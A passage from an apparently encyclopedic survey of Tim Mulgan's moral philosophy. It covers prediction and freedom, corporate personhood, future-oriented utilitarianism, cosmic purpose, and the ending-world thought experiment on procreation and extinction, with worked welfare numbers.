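In the predictable future, technology can reliably forecast what people will do. Some philosophers think a choice is free only if nothing settles it in advance, so they would conclude that predictable people are not free. If freedom is part of a good life, those people are missing something important. Mulgan also suggests that if being conscious involves being aware of your own freedom, then predictable beings are never truly conscious. In that case, if all digital beings are predictable, every digital future is an unconscious one.

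Many philosophers would reject the first step. Your friends may be certain that you will turn down a bribe, and you still turn it down freely. Also, if our choices have causes that rule out freedom, they already have those causes, and a forecasting machine would only make this obvious.

Prediction does threaten liberty in a more practical way. A government that knew which argument would sway each voter could get whatever it wanted while leaving everyone formally free. Mulgan's case for procreative liberty would also be weaker, because he relied partly on Mill's view that people live better when they make major decisions for themselves. If a program could predict better than you could whether you would be happy as a parent, the case would have to rest on the value of choosing for yourself, which a hedonist recognises only as a source of pleasure.

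Extreme abundance could do similar damage. Mulgan imagines a "cornucopia machine" that can make anything, given the right information. Whoever owned the only such machine could reasonably hope to impose a minority's preferences on everyone else indefinitely. Liberal rules appeal to people partly because nobody can be sure of staying in power, but the machine's owner could be sure of it.

### Why one code has to cover all of them

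We cannot wait to see which future arrives before deciding what to teach, because the people we teach will help bring it about. Children taught that only pleasure matters might move into virtual reality without hesitation, and children taught that only flesh-and-blood humans matter might mistreat billions of conscious digital beings. Mulgan therefore wants a code flexible enough for the full range of credible futures. The existing literature on moral uncertainty gives him little help, because it is mostly about competing theories of right action and his problem is uncertainty about what makes a life go well.

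This flexibility has a drawback. We have rules partly because people miscalculate in their own favour, and a generation with an open mind about well-being could easily settle on whichever theory required the least sacrifice. For example, people who wanted to keep burning coal would find it convenient to believe that their descendants will be happy in virtual reality.

Because Mulgan ranks codes by expected well-being, he may also have to prefer a code he would not want, one that welcomes our replacement by digital beings even if they are probably not conscious. Suppose that this code yields a million units of well-being if the digital beings are conscious and none if they are not, while a cautious code, which keeps human beings around, yields one unit. The code that welcomes replacement then ranks higher whenever the chance that the digital beings are conscious is above one in a million.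 Mulgan could answer that parents would find it very hard to teach children to welcome their own replacement. He could also answer that a cautious generation might investigate consciousness first and still create the digital population later. The second answer seems better to me, but it works only if waiting does not rule out creating that population.

### Which corporations are persons

Companies and states are another kind of powerful artificial agent, and people already live with them. In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2019), Mulgan looks for a "temporally robust" account of corporate agency, meaning one that will help people deal with corporate groups in a range of credible futures. In particular, he wants to leave our descendants the moral resources to prevent a takeover by corporate groups that care nothing for people.

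Companies today need human workers and customers, and this limits what they can do. In a broken world, a company that owned most of the water would need people much less than they needed it. In a digital future, AIs and other digital beings could do every job, and a company could keep pursuing its aims with no humans in it. AI agents now do much of the work at some companies, though people still own and run those companies.

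Philosophers disagree about whether groups are responsible for anything. In *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues summarise several rival views from the special issue that includes Mulgan's paper. Tobey Scharding wants to hold only individuals responsible. After the Wells Fargo scandal, in which staff opened bogus accounts, she would examine how workplace values shaped individual decisions. Jon Garthoff thinks corporations have obligations, because they can deliberate and act, but no rights of their own, because they feel nothing. According to *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, many authors likewise grant that corporations are agents but resist the idea that they deserve rights.

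Mulgan defends what he calls moralised extreme collectivism. The view is extreme because it holds that some corporate groups are full moral persons, with rights as well as responsibilities. He calls it moralised because a group qualifies only if it is reliably disposed to respond appropriately to moral reasons. Groups that fail this test do not count as agents at all. He cites business corporations' large contribution to climate change as an example of unreliability.

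Mulgan's test is unusual. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes a large group of theorists who identify collective agents by their rational decision-making. A ruthless company could easily pass that test, as could a company run entirely by ruthless machines, but neither could claim the rights of a person under Mulgan's test.

But it also seems to free the worst companies from blame. Many people blame BP for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. If BP was morally unreliable, then on Mulgan's account it was not an agent, and we cannot blame it any more than we can blame a hurricane. Garrath Williams raises a similar puzzle in the same issue. If less capable agents are less culpable, then a company with second-rate executives would be less responsible for its misdeeds. Mulgan could reply that we don't need to blame a dangerous thing in order to break it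 up, and that we can still punish the individuals involved, as Scharding proposes. This would deal with BP, but it would not help much with a company that had no human members.

Garthoff's view looks simpler, since it lets us hold a bad company to its obligations without giving any company rights. However, it makes rights depend on consciousness, and people in a digital future might be unable to settle questions about consciousness. They could observe how a group behaves, but a good record is weak evidence of a reliable disposition, because a group that wanted the rights of a person would have reason to behave well until it got them. A powerful group might also help design the test.

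### A collective and pessimistic ethic

In *Utilitarianism* (2020), a short book in a Cambridge series on ethics, Mulgan argues on utilitarian grounds that concern for future people should dominate our ethical thinking. He reasons that we should direct scarce resources to where they will best promote well-being. Theorists' attention is one such resource, so they should work on whatever matters most for future well-being. These priorities change with the times, which is why he gives so much space to climate change and new technology.

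Mulgan says that an adequate future ethic must be collective, because no individual can do much about the threats he has in mind. In the corporate agency issue, Stephanie Collins gives the example of the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic. Each person's contribution to it is negligible, so a theory that assesses one act at a time has trouble finding anything wrong. Asking what code we should teach avoids this difficulty, because it starts from what we could do together.

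The ethic must also be pessimistic. In *Mill for a Broken World*, an essay summarised on PhilPeople, Mulgan complains that modern political philosophers mostly assume that favourable conditions will last and that things will go better for the next generation. On those assumptions, we can help our descendants largely by getting on with our own lives. If the assumptions are false, our interests may conflict with our descendants'.

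An obvious objection is that utilitarians should weight each future by its probability, including the very good ones that technology might bring, rather than be optimists or pessimists. If our descendants turn out to be much richer than we are, every sacrifice we make for them transfers resources from poorer people to richer ones. The best defence of Mulgan is that saving too little is the worse mistake, because it could leave later people without food, while saving too much would only deprive affluent people of some comforts. This is a good reason to insure against bad futures, but it relies on expected value, so it would fail if those futures became improbable enough.

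Letting future people's interests dominate also disadvantages people alive now. Utilitarians often defend their heavy demands on the rich by pointing to the much heavier burdens poor people bear without help. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on moral demands and the far future, this defence fails once the far future comes first, because utilitarians are then supposed to neglect their poorer contemporaries. Mulgan's pessimism partly restores this defence, because if future people will be worse off than us, then helping them is helping the poor. But that doesn't help people who are hungry today, and they would be far outnumbered in any count that included all future generations.

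## Human extinction and value beyond humanity (2015 to 2025)

Future people can dominate utilitarian ethics only if there will be a great many of them. In *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), Mulgan supposes instead that humanity is about to die out. He had argued in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) that human beings don't matter to anything larger than themselves, and how bad their extinction would be depends partly on whether that is true.

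### A cosmic purpose that leaves us out

Mulgan calls his view ananthropocentric purposivism, which holds that the universe has a purpose but human beings are irrelevant to it. He offers it as an alternative to atheism and what he calls benevolent theism. As Peter Forrest explains in *Review of Purpose in the Universe* (2017), a benevolent theist believes that God loves each individual human being, that humans are an essential part of God's plan, and that God created the cosmos partly because it would contain them. Mulgan denies all three claims. He leaves open whether the purpose belongs to a personal God or is impersonal, as in the philosopher John Leslie's "axiarchism", the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should.

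*Purpose in the Universe* opens with the sentence "Our universe is religiously ambiguous" (quoted in Rennick's 2017 review). Mulgan means that reasonable people can look at the same evidence and become either theists or atheists. He accepts the best arguments on both sides.

Mulgan takes the arguments for a cosmic purpose from theists. He thinks such a purpose best explains why there is something rather than nothing and why our universe is friendly to life. He finds the usual alternatives, such as brute fact or a multitude of universes, weaker. He also believes that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and that a purely material universe could not contain such facts. He sees mystics as something like moral experts, more in tune with the cosmic purpose than the rest of us.

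Mulgan takes from atheists the arguments against a God who cares about us. In a universe this large and old, intelligent life has probably arisen many times, and much of it is probably more advanced than we are. The suffering of humans and other animals is compatible with a loving God only if the victims survive death, and Mulgan finds little support for survival outside Hindu and Buddhist ideas of rebirth. A loving God would presumably also have left people less divided about religion. Atheists conclude from these arguments that there is no God, but Mulgan concludes that the universe's purpose concerns something other than us.

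Human welfare still matters on this view, and we still have reason to care about one another. But Mulgan thinks we overrate the individual relative to the collective, and that the objective scale of value has a threshold below which things have no cosmic significance. It seems to follow that human extinction could be a disaster for us without being a failure for the universe.

Forrest argues against the threshold by saying that few people worry about killing slugs to protect a salad because our time and resources are limited. God would have no such limits, so Forrest expects a God who cared about superior beings to care appropriately about us and about slugs too. The reviewer of *Purpose in the Universe* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a Christian theist, makes the related point that if our limited abilities make us irrelevant, then any finite creature is irrelevant, because a more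 able one is always possible.

It would not really help Mulgan to reply that an impersonal purpose has no attention to divide and so cannot neglect anybody. If the universe exists because of what is good, and human happiness is objectively good, it is hard to see why our happiness shouldn't be at least a tiny part of the reason. He would do better to rely on the argument from evil, a reply the Notre Dame reviewer anticipates. The amount of suffering would then be the evidence that nothing is looking after us, and the threshold would be only a possible explanation. But the argument from scale would then add much less than it first appears to.

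### Two hundred years' notice

In Mulgan's ending world, humanity knows that it will unavoidably die out in two hundred years. Neither the people alive when the news arrives nor their children will see the end. Mulgan introduced the case in an article whose title puns on Brad Hooker's name. He then used it in *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), a book of imaginary debates and lectures by philosophers who live in that world, and in a chapter with the same title.

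Mulgan told Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024) that the ending world is a credible future as well as a thought experiment. This is harder to accept than the same claim about the broken world. Climate change could plausibly leave us short of food, but it is difficult to think of a discovery that would make extinction both certain and two centuries away. An ending world in which people merely believe they are doomed is much more credible, and most of his questions would arise there too.

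In *From Brad to Worse* (2022), Mulgan tests procreative liberty. He first reviews what rule consequentialists have argued about having children, then applies the theory to broken futures, and finally turns to extinction. In ordinary conditions, the defence of liberty relies on a forecast that free people will have neither far too many children nor far too few. In *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations* (2022), Julia Mosquera doubts even this forecast. She argues that very low fertility could eventually lead to extinction, and that excessive procreation would also prevent the best consequences. To illustrate the first danger, suppose that women have 1.5 children each on average when 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is then about 71 per cent as large as the last, and after eight generations the population is down to about 7 per cent of its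 original size.

A broken future makes the forecast less reliable, because an extra child may take food from someone else. A rule consequentialist can still defend a limited liberty to have children in such a future. Parents who see scarcity around them may choose smaller families, and officials who decided who could have children might do more harm than good. The lexical level also falls as people get used to having less, so parents could still expect their children to live above it. All of this assumes that later generations can survive.

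### Eight generations

Two hundred years is about eight generations of 25 years. Some invented numbers make Mulgan's challenge easier to see. Suppose that every generation is the same size and that an ordinary life has a welfare of 60. In the last generation, welfare is −10, because people die young and have nobody to follow them. In the generation before it, welfare is 20.

| Generation | Born in years | Age at the end | Welfare if all eight are born | Welfare if births stop after seven |
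|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0–125 | Over 75 or already dead | 60 each | 60 each |
| 6 | 125–150 | 50–75 | 60 | 20 |
| 7 | 150–175 | 25–50 | 20 | −10 |
| 8 | 175–200 | Under 25 | −10 | Never born |
| Total | | | 370 | 310 |

A permissive code lets the seventh generation have children whose lives will not be worth living. This violates Mulgan's own limit on procreative liberty, which requires parents to be very sure that a child's life will be worth living. But if the seventh generation has no children, it becomes the last, and its own welfare falls to −10. The sixth generation can foresee this, so it is not allowed to have children either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the people who first heard the news, so nobody can meet the condition for having children.

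Maximising total welfare leads to the opposite conclusion. Each extra generation raises the total by 60, because its parents and grandparents gain more than it suffers. A code chosen for its total welfare would therefore encourage people to keep having children to the end, and might even have to require it if too few wanted to. Both approaches threaten procreative liberty, and under this one the eighth generation would exist largely for the benefit of other people.

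Leaving the decision to individuals might produce something in between. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 1,000 people in the first would be followed by only eight in the last. There would be far fewer victims, but they would grow up in a nearly empty world with hardly anyone to look after them.

Giuseppe Rocché describes a similar chain in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*. He considers people who think that adding anyone to the world is bad in itself. They might still let a generation replace itself to avoid a painful extinction, since it creates only about as many people as it saves. Rocché expects many readers to find this a "cunning casuistry". The parents know that their children will face the same choice, so they are indirectly responsible for every generation that follows. Their responsibility is even clearer in the ending world,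 because they know exactly when someone will be unable to pass the problem on.

The unravelling depends on why the last lives go badly. If the only problem is dying young, the unravelling stops quickly. If a good life takes at least forty years, for example, people could have children freely until year 160 and then stop, and everyone would get forty years. This would restrict liberty modestly, and most parents could probably learn to accept it. If the problem is being last, no date for stopping is early enough, because some generation will always be last. So a rule consequentialist needs to know whether people can live well when nobody will come after them.

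### Living without successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. By "afterlife" he means other people continuing to live after we have died. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In another case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler expects people to be despondent and to lose interest in much of what they used to do. Cancer research is the obvious example, because it may take longer than the researchers have. He thinks people would also lose interest in art and scholarship, and perhaps in ordinary pleasures.

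Other philosophers replied that Scheffler overstates the damage. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that music and friendship seem worth having whether or not anyone comes later. Susan Wolf thought that people facing doomsday might find new value in looking after one another. Mark Johnston asked whether Scheffler had turned life into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. If our lives get their value from later lives, and those get theirs from lives later still, the value of them all depends on a final generation with no successors. Humanity will certainly end one day, so on this reasoning our lives would already be worthless, which few people can believe.

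Mulgan cites this debate in the chapter *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), and his case improves on Scheffler's in two ways. First, people in the ending world can choose whether to have children, unlike people in the infertile world. Second, they have time to prepare. Scheffler describes how people with our values would react to sudden news of extinction, but Mulgan's eighth generation will have grown up knowing about it, and seven generations of parents could have prepared them for it.

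Mulgan's main thesis in the book is that we owe it to future people to launch multigenerational projects that transform our inherited traditions and values, so that these will still make sense at humanity's end. He asks whether we could equip our descendants to flourish in an ending world, even though we may be unable to imagine flourishing there ourselves.

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope*, one of the works he draws on, suggests what such a transformation might involve. Lear writes about the Crow, a Native American people whose way of life centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. Warriors showed courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. Once the Crow had moved to a reservation and stopped fighting, nobody could be brave in that way. They still valued courage, and their chief, Plenty Coups, helped them towards a different idea of it,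 which involved facing an unknown future and learning from others.

People in the ending world might treat achievement similarly. A scientist who now hopes that others will build on her results might come to value understanding something for its own sake. A composer might write for the people who will hear the last performance. It is much less clear what could replace a parent's hopes. The Crow also had descendants, who could benefit from what Plenty Coups had done, so their example shows only that a people can survive the end of a way of life, not that it can be content with the end of everything.

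Under Mulgan's proposal, the first seven generations would each have a worthwhile project in preparing the next, but this requires an eighth generation to prepare. If the early generations keep having children partly to give their own work a point, they are using the last people, much as in the numerical example above. Mulgan's thesis covers what we would owe the eighth generation if it is going to exist. Whether anyone should create it depends on how likely the preparation is to work. If preparation raised the last generation's welfare from −10 to, say, 30, parents could have children with a much clearer conscience and the unravelling would never start. No society has tried anything like this, so nobody could be very sure that it would work.

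### Debates in the ending world

Mulgan's imaginary philosophers also argue about pessimism, God, historical injustice and virtual reality. Several familiar positions look different in their world.

David Benatar, whom Mulgan cites, is the best-known defender of the view that having children is always wrong. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Coming into existence therefore has a real disadvantage and no real advantage over never existing. The usual objection is that humanity would die out if everyone agreed with him. This objection is weaker in the ending world, where humanity will die out anyway and people disagree only about when. Rivka Weinberg, in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2015), is more permissive. She would let parents impose a risk on a child if it would have been rational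 for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth in exchange for permission to have children on those terms. The seventh generation could benefit from that exchange, but the eighth would take the risk and have no use for the permission.

Belief in a benevolent God also becomes harder to defend, because theists have to explain why God would let the whole species die on a known date. People could still hope to meet again after death, but they would have to rely almost entirely on this hope, because there would be no prospect of a better future on Earth. Ananthropocentric purposivism fits the facts more easily but is less comforting. Someone who shared Mulgan's interest in a life of pure contemplation might still find something worth doing that needs no successors.

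In the ending world, any historical injustice that people have not put right by year 200 will remain. Today, by contrast, a government can promise to return stolen land gradually, or leave the matter to its successors. The deadline makes repair more urgent, but it also changes what repair can achieve. A community that lost its language could relearn it, but only a few generations would speak it.

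Virtual reality may be most tempting here. A machine could give people the experience of living in a world with a long future, including the belief that later generations will remember them. The machine would meet the need Scheffler describes if that need is only psychological. But if he is right that some activities are actually worth less without successors, people in the machine would be wasting their time without knowing it, though a hedonist would see nothing wrong with that.

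The chapter is meant to encourage readers to explore such questions rather than to defend particular answers, while the book defends the thesis about transforming our values. The book seems to have attracted little published discussion so far. Claudia Blöser, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, reviewed it for *Utilitas* in *Tim Mulgan, Philosophy for an Ending World* (2025).

### How much to give up to prevent extinction

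Mulgan stipulates that nobody in the ending world can prevent extinction. In our world we may be able to, and a utilitarian has to decide how much we should sacrifice to improve our chances. Hooker's ideal code includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters. He thinks the burden of getting everyone to internalise this rule limits how much can be required of them.

Patrick Kaczmarek argues in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) that this limit disappears when the disaster is extinction. He supposes that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. Reducing the probability of extinction by 0.00001 would then save 100 billion lives on average, more than ten times the number of people alive today. The burden of teaching people a demanding rule is unlikely to be that large.

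This seems to be a serious problem for a theory whose main attraction is that it asks less of us. Kaczmarek thinks the theory survives, because we can reduce the risk indirectly. Sending inspectors to nuclear facilities would be a direct way to prevent nuclear war, while sending food and clothing to poor people in an unstable region would help them immediately and might also make war less likely. He argues that removing lasting global harms such as hunger significantly improves our long-run chances of survival, so we should expect life to get better under the demanding rule. Institutions would set the priorities, so ordinary people would not have to work them out and would learn only a general rule about minimising the risk.

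The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested to Kaczmarek that faster development might bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replies that the danger of a new technology depends mainly on how well we manage its arrival, and that a world without hunger would manage it better. He borrows Bostrom's analogy that running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the risk. But he admits that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will affect the far future.

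That admission weakens his reassurance more than his argument for the demand. It would be a remarkable coincidence if feeding the hungry were also the best way to prevent every kind of extinction. If a direct method worked even slightly better, the same enormous numbers would imply that we should use it and let the hungry wait. Someone who sees no moral reason to create happy people can ignore most of those numbers, and Kaczmarek accepts that his argument won't persuade such a reader as it stands. He suggests restating it with a broken world in place of extinction.

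His arithmetic also matters for people who think they are living in an ending world. If extinction is certain, only eight generations are at stake and the huge numbers no longer apply. But suppose there is one chance in a hundred thousand that the scientists are wrong, and that humanity would then have the same 10^16 lives ahead of it. Keeping the species going until the predicted date would have an expected value of 100 billion lives. A rule consequentialist who wanted to maximise expected welfare would have to teach people to keep having children, even if the last of them would almost certainly suffer as a result.
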